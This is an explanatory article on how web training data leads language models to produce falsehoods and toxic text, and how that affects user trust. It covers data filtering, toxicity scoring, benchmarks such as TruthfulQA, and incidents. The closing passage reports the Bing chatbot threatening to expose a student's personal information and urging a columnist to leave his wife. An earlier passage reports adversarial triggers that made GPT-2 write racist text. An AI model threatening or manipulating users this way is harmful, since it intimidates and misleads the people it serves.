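# False and offensive output from language models trained on web text, and its effect on user trust

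## How scraped text becomes model output

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies train these models on large collections of text, much of it gathered automatically from public web pages, and offer them to the public as assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The assistants sometimes produce false statements or abusive text. Some of this output repeats material from web pages and some does not, which affects what developers can do about it and how far users should trust the assistants.

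In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, which Claude produced in April 2026, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, published in 2018, is a qualitative study of workshops in which two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, wrote poems about environmental change. It did not look at memory and contains no figure of 27%. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. He adds that he was using the top model of the time and that, in his own use, things are now much better.

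Such an output is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, use a narrower definition, content that is convincing as language but factually incorrect. The wider definition suits summaries better because it includes true claims that the source doesn't support. The claim that poetry improves memory by 27% would have been a hallucination in a summary of Illingworth's paper even if another study had found that effect.

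### From web page to training text

Few developers publish every step of their process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves what it finds. The team took 104 releases of the archive, running to the end of 2024, and removed the page code to leave the readable text.

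The team started with 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and used a language classifier to remove pages that were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The team then deduplicated these, first deleting exact copies, which made up two thirds of them, and then near-copies that differed only in details such as headers and footers. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion web documents, less than 4% of the original number.

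A second classifier, trained to distinguish question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from ordinary web pages, then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. A well-written page about a worthless cure can score as well as one about a real cure. Deduplication reduces the number of word-for-word copies of a hoax, but it doesn't remove paraphrases. Developers target offensive text more directly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content and spam among the material the company filters out, and in its documentation for GPT-5.6 OpenAI also mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful content.

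Developers measure a collection of text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The Olmo 3 mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks combined. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes another openly documented model, which used a much smaller mix that was roughly 80% web text.

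After this main stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on another 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of which were synthetic, or written by other models. Some of the synthetic text consists of questions and answers made from Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, so a claim from a Reddit thread can reach the model twice, once as a web page and once as a tidier question and answer.

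Commercial collections are larger and more mixed. Developers that sell models in the European Union publish summaries of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, partners' data, users' conversations (subject to their privacy settings), synthetic text from earlier GPT models, work by hired professionals, and transcripts of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus licensed data and text from physical documents that the company acquired.

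The form also asks which domains the developer crawled. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had named specific websites. So when a commercial model states a falsehood, an outsider usually cannot check whether it appeared in the training text.

### From training text to answer

Pretraining is the first training stage. The model receives a stretch of text from the collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token. OpenAI illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained model gives "right" a probability of 0.60, "around" 0.25, "back" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. If the sentence in the collection ends in "right", the penalty is the negative logarithm of that word's probability, −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it ended in "back", the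 penalty would be −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and moves on to the next token. It repeats this trillions of times.

To write, the model makes the same prediction, picks a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. If it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will finish the sentence with "right" about 60 times in 100 and with "around" about 25 times. This is why the same question can get different answers.

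The model produces factual statements by the same arithmetic. Suppose it is completing a sentence that begins "The paper appeared in", and it gives the correct year, 2018, a probability of 0.45, 2019 a probability of 0.30 and all other years together 0.25. A random draw then produces a wrong year 55% of the time. Always choosing the most probable year would fix this case, but not a case where a wrong year is the most probable. The penalty in training depends only on what the text says, so a false sentence in the collection makes the model more likely to reproduce it, just as a true one does.

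As OpenAI stresses, a model's file contains only weights, not copies of its training text. But if a sentence recurs often enough in that text, it can become so probable that the model reproduces it nearly word for word.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If someone types a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developers of Olmo 3 trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and last by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards the good ones. A program can grade answers in mathematics or coding, but open conversation needs a less exact judge. Whether a model learns to abstain (to answer "I don't know") depends partly on whether the grader gives a lucky guess more credit than an abstention.

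The largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days for the base stages and nine for post-training. Post-training also starts from weights that web text has already shaped, so it can make a bad output rarer without removing what the model learned from the source page.

Many assistants also use retrieval: they query a search engine or document store and add the text they find to the model's input, along with the user's question. The retrieved text changes which next words are probable without changing the model's weights. The rest of the input also affects these probabilities, including the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the assistant).

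### Four origins of a bad output

Suppose a small-town bridge opened in 1921, but an old guidebook misprinted the year as 1911 and dozens of websites repeated the error. A model trained on those sites answers "1911", which is a copied falsehood. If no page gave a year, the model would still have to put something after "The bridge opened in". If it wrote "1934", that would be an invented falsehood, because the claim appeared in no source.

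False output can also come from text the assistant receives while answering. Even if the training text had the right date for the bridge, the assistant may search the web, find a hotel's page with the misprint and repeat it. If a tour company runs the assistant and its instructions say that the bridge is the oldest in the country, visitors get this answer whatever the training text contains. A user can also cause false output by typing a false premise or asking for lies.

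Abusive text arises in the same ways. A model can reproduce a slur-filled joke from a forum, write a new insult, quote a vicious comment from a page it has just fetched, or play an abusive character at the user's request.

Cases of the last two origins are often easy to trace because the text responsible still exists. *There is No Such Thing as Forgetting (Says an English Opium-Eater)*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes how Claude misquoted the writer Thomas De Quincey. Its author traced the error to a website that had the quotation wrong. As for instructions, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 about events that happened after its training data ended. Anthropic included this notice so that the assistant would not deny those events, but false information could reach the model in the same way.

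Copied and invented falsehoods are harder to tell apart in cases like Illingworth's 27%, which is not in his paper. The figure looks invented, but it could conceivably have come from another text about poetry and memory, and he does not mention whether he gave Claude the paper itself or only its title. The distinction matters because cleaning the training text can remove copied errors, such as the bridge's misprinted 1911, but not invented ones such as 1934, which was never in the text.

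### What a toxicity score measures

Researchers can check a date against a record, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a sentence is offensive, so they have mostly relied on toxicity scores. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion.

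The score runs from 0 to 1. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) interprets it as the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object to that kind of interpretation in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw calibrated the scale on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any ordinary body of text. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would find the text toxic, or that it is twice as toxic as a text scoring 0.4.

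Their more serious complaint is that the classifier scores a short text without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It can give a high score to "They called us vermin and told us to get out", although the speaker is the victim, and may pass "Families like that tend to bring a street down", which contains no rude word. As a result, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the classifier marks replies to hate speech as hateful, penalises slurs that a group has reclaimed, and misses hatred that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

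Filters that screen web pages for training data can confuse text that discusses a harm with text that promotes it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) points out that a medical article on suicide prevention can set off a filter because it contains the word "self-harm", and proposes separating the two kinds of text. The confusion does more damage when developers clean their training text with the same classifier that researchers later use to grade the model, because the grade will not reveal the filter's mistakes.

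Perspective API is also shutting down, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. After that, nobody will be able to use it to score new text or recompute old results.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a user's belief that the system's answers are accurate and its conduct acceptable. A user may believe one without the other, finding an assistant's facts dependable but its jokes disgusting. Reliance means acting on an answer, whether or not the user says they trust it. For example, a student with a deadline may paste in a summary they distrust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers treat trust and reliance as separate ideas but tend to measure both by counting how often people follow the system's advice.

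A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, for example, eighty should be correct. Ryser and colleagues, following John Lee and Katrina See's older model of trust in automation, also call a user's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust, or overtrust, leads to overreliance, where users accept wrong answers, while undertrust makes them miss help the system could have given.

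*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defines two measurable rates: how often a user accepts correct output and how often the user catches incorrect output. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, and keeps all 20 errors. A warier user accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and catches 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so she loses eight right answers but keeps only five errors. If the questions concern drug doses, her result is plainly better, although she would score lower on a survey of trust in the assistant. A third user, who rejects all 100 answers, avoids every error but also loses all 80 right answers.

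A fall in trust is sometimes the right result, because users may have trusted an assistant more than its accuracy justified. Trust should fall only for the tasks the assistant does badly. An assistant may be excellent at correcting grammar and poor at citing court cases, so a user who learns of an invented case has reason to doubt its other citations but not its grammar corrections. Accuracy also changes between models, and a level of suspicion that suited one model may be excessive for its successor. Illingworth sees the opposite danger in his own habits, since people stop looking for mistakes when there are fewer of them. He still opens the original source of every number he intends to repeat, which takes him about two minutes.

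All of this assumes that someone can establish which answers were right. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths is better in a storm. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. It is unclear whether the hiker's trust was misplaced, because the tool was right about the distance but distance was not what mattered most. Calibration is a usable standard for dates, doses and citations, but a much weaker one for advice whose goal is unsettled.

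## Offensive text traced to web data, 2016–2021

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American girl. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some racist or sexist, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, then apologized (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

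On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each user. A day later, Fortune added that Microsoft had designed Tay to repeat users' statements, as earlier chatbots did, apparently without a filter for slurs. Users soon discovered that they could tell Tay to repeat after them, so many of the worst tweets, though not all, were users' own words. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, and outsiders cannot tell whether that reply came from other users' messages or from the public data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

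Most of what is known about Microsoft's Tay suggests that its users caused its offensive output. This makes it a poor example of what can go wrong when developers train on web text, although the Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts* page cites it as one. Microsoft could have prevented much of the abuse by removing Tay's repeat function and blocking some words. A model that has learned abusive language in pretraining is harder to fix, because it can produce such language without provocation.

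### GPT-2 and Reddit's links

Researchers studied that problem mostly on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers wanted varied web text but found much of Common Crawl unintelligible. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how they instead collected every outside link from posts on the forum site Reddit that had a score ("karma") of at least 3 from users' votes. This gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some low-quality text, they had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they called WebText.

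Radford and colleagues used votes instead of human editors, whom they considered too expensive. They took a score of 3 as a sign that other users had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. Such a score is weak evidence that the page was true or civil, and an article full of contempt can easily collect three votes in a forum whose members share that contempt.

OpenAI did not publish WebText. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, warns on its GPT-2 page that the training data contains a lot of unfiltered internet content, and quotes OpenAI's statement that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". In its November 2019 post on the final GPT-2 release, OpenAI acknowledged that language models have biases and called for standards for studying them.

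In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that a short, nonsensical prompt led the smallest GPT-2 to write an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. The same prompt did so in 58% of samples from a version about three times as large. Ordinary users would be very unlikely to type that prompt, so the result shows that GPT-2 could write such statements but not how often users would see them.

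Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, gave GPT-2 everyday openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for". They changed only the group mentioned and collected 500 continuations for each group and type of opening. They measured "regard", or how well or badly a sentence makes the reader think of the group. Sentiment software was not enough, because it rated a sentence about someone working as a pimp as neutral.

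GPT-2 wrote more negative continuations about Black people than about white people, and more about gay people than about straight people. Its continuations were more negative about women when the opening was about jobs, and more negative about men when it was about reputation. The regard classifier was trained on only 212 labelled sentences and was right about four times in five, so small differences are weak evidence. An older Google model trained on news articles showed smaller gaps between groups. This is consistent with the bias coming from the training text, although the two models also differed in design.

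### RealToxicityPrompts

For the largest test of this period, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText that other researchers had built from Reddit links. They scored the sentences for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of that scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt. They counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, which made about 22,000 of the prompts toxic and 77,000 non-toxic.

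Five base models each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Gehman and colleagues then calculated two figures. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

A small example with invented scores, using two prompts and four continuations each, shows how the figures work:

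| | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.62 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Prompt B | 0.03, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.46, and the toxicity probability is 1 in 2. The plain average of all eight scores is only 0.19. The first two figures describe the worst output in a batch, which suits a company worried about a single screenshot, but they are a poor guide to a typical output.

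With toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 88%. With harmless prompts, the probability was still 48%, and the expected maximum toxicity was 0.51. The other four models had probabilities from 44% to 60% on harmless prompts. GPT-3, with more than a thousand times as many weights as the GPT-2 version tested, scored 50%. Some harmless prompts led every model to produce highly toxic text. These prompts often ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase that an insult could easily complete, such as "full of".

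The 48% is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic, not the share of all GPT-2's continuations that were. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. The harmless prompts were also unusual. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only about 22% of the prompts did, so more than a third of the harmless prompts must have come from toxic sentences. In many of those, the abuse came in the second half. A user typing ordinary sentences would have seen toxic text less often.

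The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. The highest toxicity score in 100 unprompted samples from GPT-2 averaged 0.65. GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model trained on books, produced more toxic text than GPT-2, which Gehman and colleagues traced to the large amount of toxic text in the books. Without a prompt, a model called CTRL scored much lower when given a tag for Wikipedia-style text. But when it continued harmless prompts, its toxicity probability rose to 44%, close to GPT-2's.

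The team looked for the source by scoring the training text for toxicity. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of documents were toxic. In OpenAI's own WebText, which the company let them examine, the share was 4.3%, even though OpenAI had blocked links from a list of offensive forums. By matching documents to Reddit's records, they found that GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a forum Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. Of the documents in both collections that came from rated news sites, at least 12% were from sites with low or mixed reliability. Less reliable sites also tended to have more toxic articles, so removing them would reduce both falsehood and abuse.

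### How the early remedies did

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, two of which required more training. In the first, they continued training the model on non-toxic web documents and, for comparison, trained another copy on toxic ones. In the second, they tagged documents as toxic or non-toxic, trained the model on the tagged text, and put the non-toxic tag before each prompt.

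The remaining three methods changed only how the model picked its next word. A word filter set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero. "Vocabulary shifting" raised the probability of words that are common in non-toxic text. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

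| Change to GPT-2 | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Tags in the training text | 44% | 84% |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 39% | 80% |
| More training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |
| More training on toxic text | 77% | 96% |

The word filter did little because a sentence can be offensive without containing a listed word. PPLM did best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. The team therefore generated only 10 PPLM continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce offensive text and makes its figures look somewhat better than they should.

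The two copies with extra training are the study's best evidence that training text matters. They started from the same model but were trained further on different text, and one ended at 23% and the other at 77%. Yet further training on clean text did not erase what GPT-2 had already learned. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic passages, or that such passages are harder to unlearn than others.

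### Audits of larger collections

By 2021 developers had moved on to collections much larger than WebText, and few people had examined their contents. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) checked 5.8 million pages, 1% of a Common Crawl release from late 2020, with three hate-speech detectors, which flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages. The totals are similar, but the detectors often flagged different pages. The simplest, a word list, picked up slurs, while another also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories. A flagged page might therefore contain hate speech or a debate about it. The percentages are also not comparable with the 2.1% and 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues obtained with a different classifier.

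Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter, which ranks each page by how predictable its text is to a model trained on Wikipedia. In the best-scoring third of pages, the share with at least three sexual terms fell from 1.36% to 0.42%. Hate speech hardly changed, and by one detector it was slightly more common in the best third (5.8%) than in the whole sample (5.2%). Grammatical, encyclopaedic prose about racial conspiracies will pass this kind of filter.

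The other audit covered C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 release. It holds 156 billion tokens from 365 million documents. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that its largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of the text from those offices was probably machine-translated, some of it from imperfect scans.

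C4's makers had removed every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. This rule removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, about a fifth of the text that would otherwise have remained. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages about gay, lesbian and transgender people.

Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of an ethnic bias. They gave 294,000 multiple-choice questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model that Google had trained on C4. Each question described people of two ethnicities and asked, for instance, which of them was a bad driver. Its answers tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New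 York Times* and absent in articles from Al Jazeera. The match between C4 and the model's answers suggests that the text may have contributed to the bias, but Dodge and colleagues did not test this by retraining the model on different text.

### The "stochastic parrots" argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known case against this way of collecting data. They argued that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. People with good internet access write more of the web, harassment drives some groups off the sites that crawlers visit, and word lists like C4's filter out some of what those groups write. A model trained on the result will repeat the dominant views, including the hateful ones. Bender and colleagues called such a model a stochastic parrot because it strings together likely sequences of words without reference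 to their meaning. Readers supply a meaning themselves and may take it for someone's considered view. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

The paper drew objections before publication. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said a draft ignored recent work on reducing bias and on making large models more efficient. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argued that the paper blamed size for problems that small models share. He also objected that it assumed, without argument, that a model should reflect language as it ought to be rather than as people use it.

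Gehman and colleagues' results support Goldberg on model size, since GPT-3 was about as toxic as a much smaller GPT-2 trained on similar text. They give less support to Dean's point, because the remedies available in 2020 still left a good deal of toxic output. But Bender and colleagues' argument about data doesn't depend on model size. Nobody can read all 156 billion tokens of C4, and it took outsiders to discover what its word-list filter had removed.

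Luccioni and Viviano doubt that researchers should want the language of Common Crawl in systems that translate text and answer questions, even if it could be called an accurate picture of modern discourse. They also doubt that it is accurate, because young English speakers from rich countries are over-represented. Dodge and colleagues' sample of C4 also suggests a skew towards rich countries. Computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, while India, with its many millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Where a page is hosted is only a rough guide to where its writer lives, but the difference is very large.

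### Cleaner scores and their cost

Unlike these studies, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested models trained from scratch on cleaned text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 that left out every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents. They also tried filtering the output, using a separate classifier to check up to four candidate continuations and pass the first that looked safe, or the least toxic of the four if none did.

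Filtering worked very well by the automatic measure. On the harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity probability fell from 44% for the ordinary model to 17% with the strictest training filter, 5% with the output filter alone, and 1% with both. C4 was already fairly clean before filtering, with only 0.6% of its documents scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% of WebText. The ordinary model still reached 44% after training on so little toxic text, which suggests either that a small amount is enough or that the score was measuring something other than toxicity.

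Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the raters also found the treated models less toxic. But they judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than expected from their scores, and after the strongest treatments, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. Many simply mentioned an identity. Of the strictest training filter's outputs scoring above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might have removed more mentions of gay people without removing much abuse.

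Part of the remaining error came from the test's cutoff at exactly 20 tokens, which can cut a harmless word in two and leave a rude one at the end. When the team used longer samples and dropped unfinished sentences, the automatic results were broadly similar, but the scores agreed better with the human ratings.

The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its average penalty per token on ordinary C4 documents rose from 2.37 to 2.66, about the same as for an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.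 African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents before this filtering.

A last comparison used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. According to Perspective API, the model trained with the strictest filter had a toxicity probability of 22% after tweets in African American English and 14% after tweets in the other dialect. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found hardly any toxicity after either, with no clear difference between them. The classifier probably caused the gap, because it tends to give African American English higher scores regardless of content. Welbl and colleagues had used the same classifier to filter the training text.

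## False statements copied and invented, 2021–2023

Welbl and colleagues could filter training text by toxicity score, but developers have no comparable score for truth, and filtering that text cannot remove claims that a model makes up. Researchers therefore needed to know how much of models' false output was learned from people and how much was invented.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Its 817 questions, which some people would answer wrongly, cover 38 categories such as health, law and finance. GPT-3's answers included the claims that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Both beliefs are popular, so they probably appeared many times in GPT-3's training text.

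Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. Most are copied, although a false sentence can be likely without having appeared in that text. Other errors don't come from imitation. GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when it is 152,643. The error probably came from GPT-3's inability to multiply numbers of that size, not from a figure in its training text.

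To build the test, the team wrote candidate questions and tried them on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They threw out the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model first.

An answer counted as truthful if it made no false claim, so a model that always answered "No comment" would have scored 100%. The team therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful.

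| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of the model's truthful answers contained no useful information. The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The models had no internet access, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse they were at separating truth from myth.

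Larger models were usually less truthful, which was the most surprising result. The largest model in one family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest wrote that you would have seven years of bad luck. Models are trained to predict text, and larger models do this more accurately. If the training text usually answers questions about broken mirrors with the superstition, a larger model will repeat it more often.

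The larger models may have done worse for another reason. The team had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the questions might have exploited a weakness specific to that model, such as trouble with unusual wording. To check, the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on these versions. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores, and the GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although they hadn't been used to select questions. These checks make imitation the more likely cause of most of the errors. They don't show that the small models knew more, since many of those models' truthful answers were uninformative.

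Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve their truthfulness more than making them larger. Early evidence supported this conclusion. Several newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, did better on the test, though still much worse than the human. Post-training of this kind is now standard, and a modern assistant will readily explain that breaking a mirror does not cause bad luck.

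TruthfulQA no longer separates current models. The questions and their reference answers have been on the web since 2021, so models may have been trained on them. Two outside reviewers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, so a difference between two scores in the middle nineties means little, even if some of the disagreements were the reviewers' mistakes. In January 2025, the researchers Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that someone using a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without reading the question.

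### How often a fact appears

TruthfulQA covers false claims that people often make, but most facts are not the subject of a popular myth, and many appear on only a few web pages. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on the number of training documents that mention it.

The researchers used trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each one, they took the main name in the question (Dante) and the main name in the answer (Florence). A program then counted the training documents that contained both names, which took about three weeks for more than two terabytes of text. The researchers compared these counts with the models' answers.

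BLOOM, an openly documented model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. When Kandpal and colleagues looked at human answers to a similar set of questions, people did best on the ones with the fewest documents, though they had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them and so were not relying on memory. The team also tested directly whether the number of documents affects a model's accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, the filtered web collection that Dodge and colleagues audited. They then chose a sample of questions, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of them (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model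 did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents that the program had matched to questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Such noise would normally hide a relationship, so the strong one the team found is more convincing.

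The two studies suggest that a model is likely to reproduce what many pages state, whether it is true, like Dante's birthplace, or false, like the bad luck from breaking a mirror. Where few pages mention a fact, the model often writes a plausible wrong answer. Kandpal and colleagues' setup encouraged guessing, because they showed the model four answered questions before each test question, and a base model will continue that pattern with another answer.

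More web text of the same sort would help little, because facts that were rare in one of the five collections the team compared tended to be rare in the others. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well from memory. Giving the model a relevant document to read worked much better. Later theoretical work explains why training leads models to guess at rare facts.

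### Galactica, Bard and Bing

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022 with a public demonstration where users could request literature reviews or encyclopaedia articles. The site carried a warning that language models can hallucinate. Galactica invented papers, attributing some to real scientists, and wrote an article that presented a history of bears in space as fact. Meta took the demonstration down after three days but left the model available to researchers.

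Galactica's training text was much cleaner than most, consisting mainly of scientific papers, with about 1% from Common Crawl. Galactica therefore probably invented the false papers rather than copying them from bad web pages. In the output about bears, the model added details to a false premise in the user's request. Meta did not trace either output to its source, so both explanations are inferences.

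Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. In Google's advertisement, someone asks which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard suggested, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. After the press reported the error, the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was about to start with outside testers.

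Bard's false claim that the Webb telescope took the first image of a planet outside the solar system was probably an altered version of a true statement. In September 2022, NASA announced that Webb had taken its first direct image of such a planet. Changing "its first" to "the first" makes the statement false. Google did not publish the source of Bard's answer. Because Bard could also draw on current web pages, the change may have occurred while it was processing a page rather than during training. In either case, removing unreliable pages would not have prevented the error, because NASA's page was accurate.

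Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The chatbot combined an OpenAI model with Bing's search engine. When one user asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, it repeatedly replied that the year was still 2022 and that he was confused. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked what it knew about him, it replied that he was a threat, and in a later chat it wrote that it would expose his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

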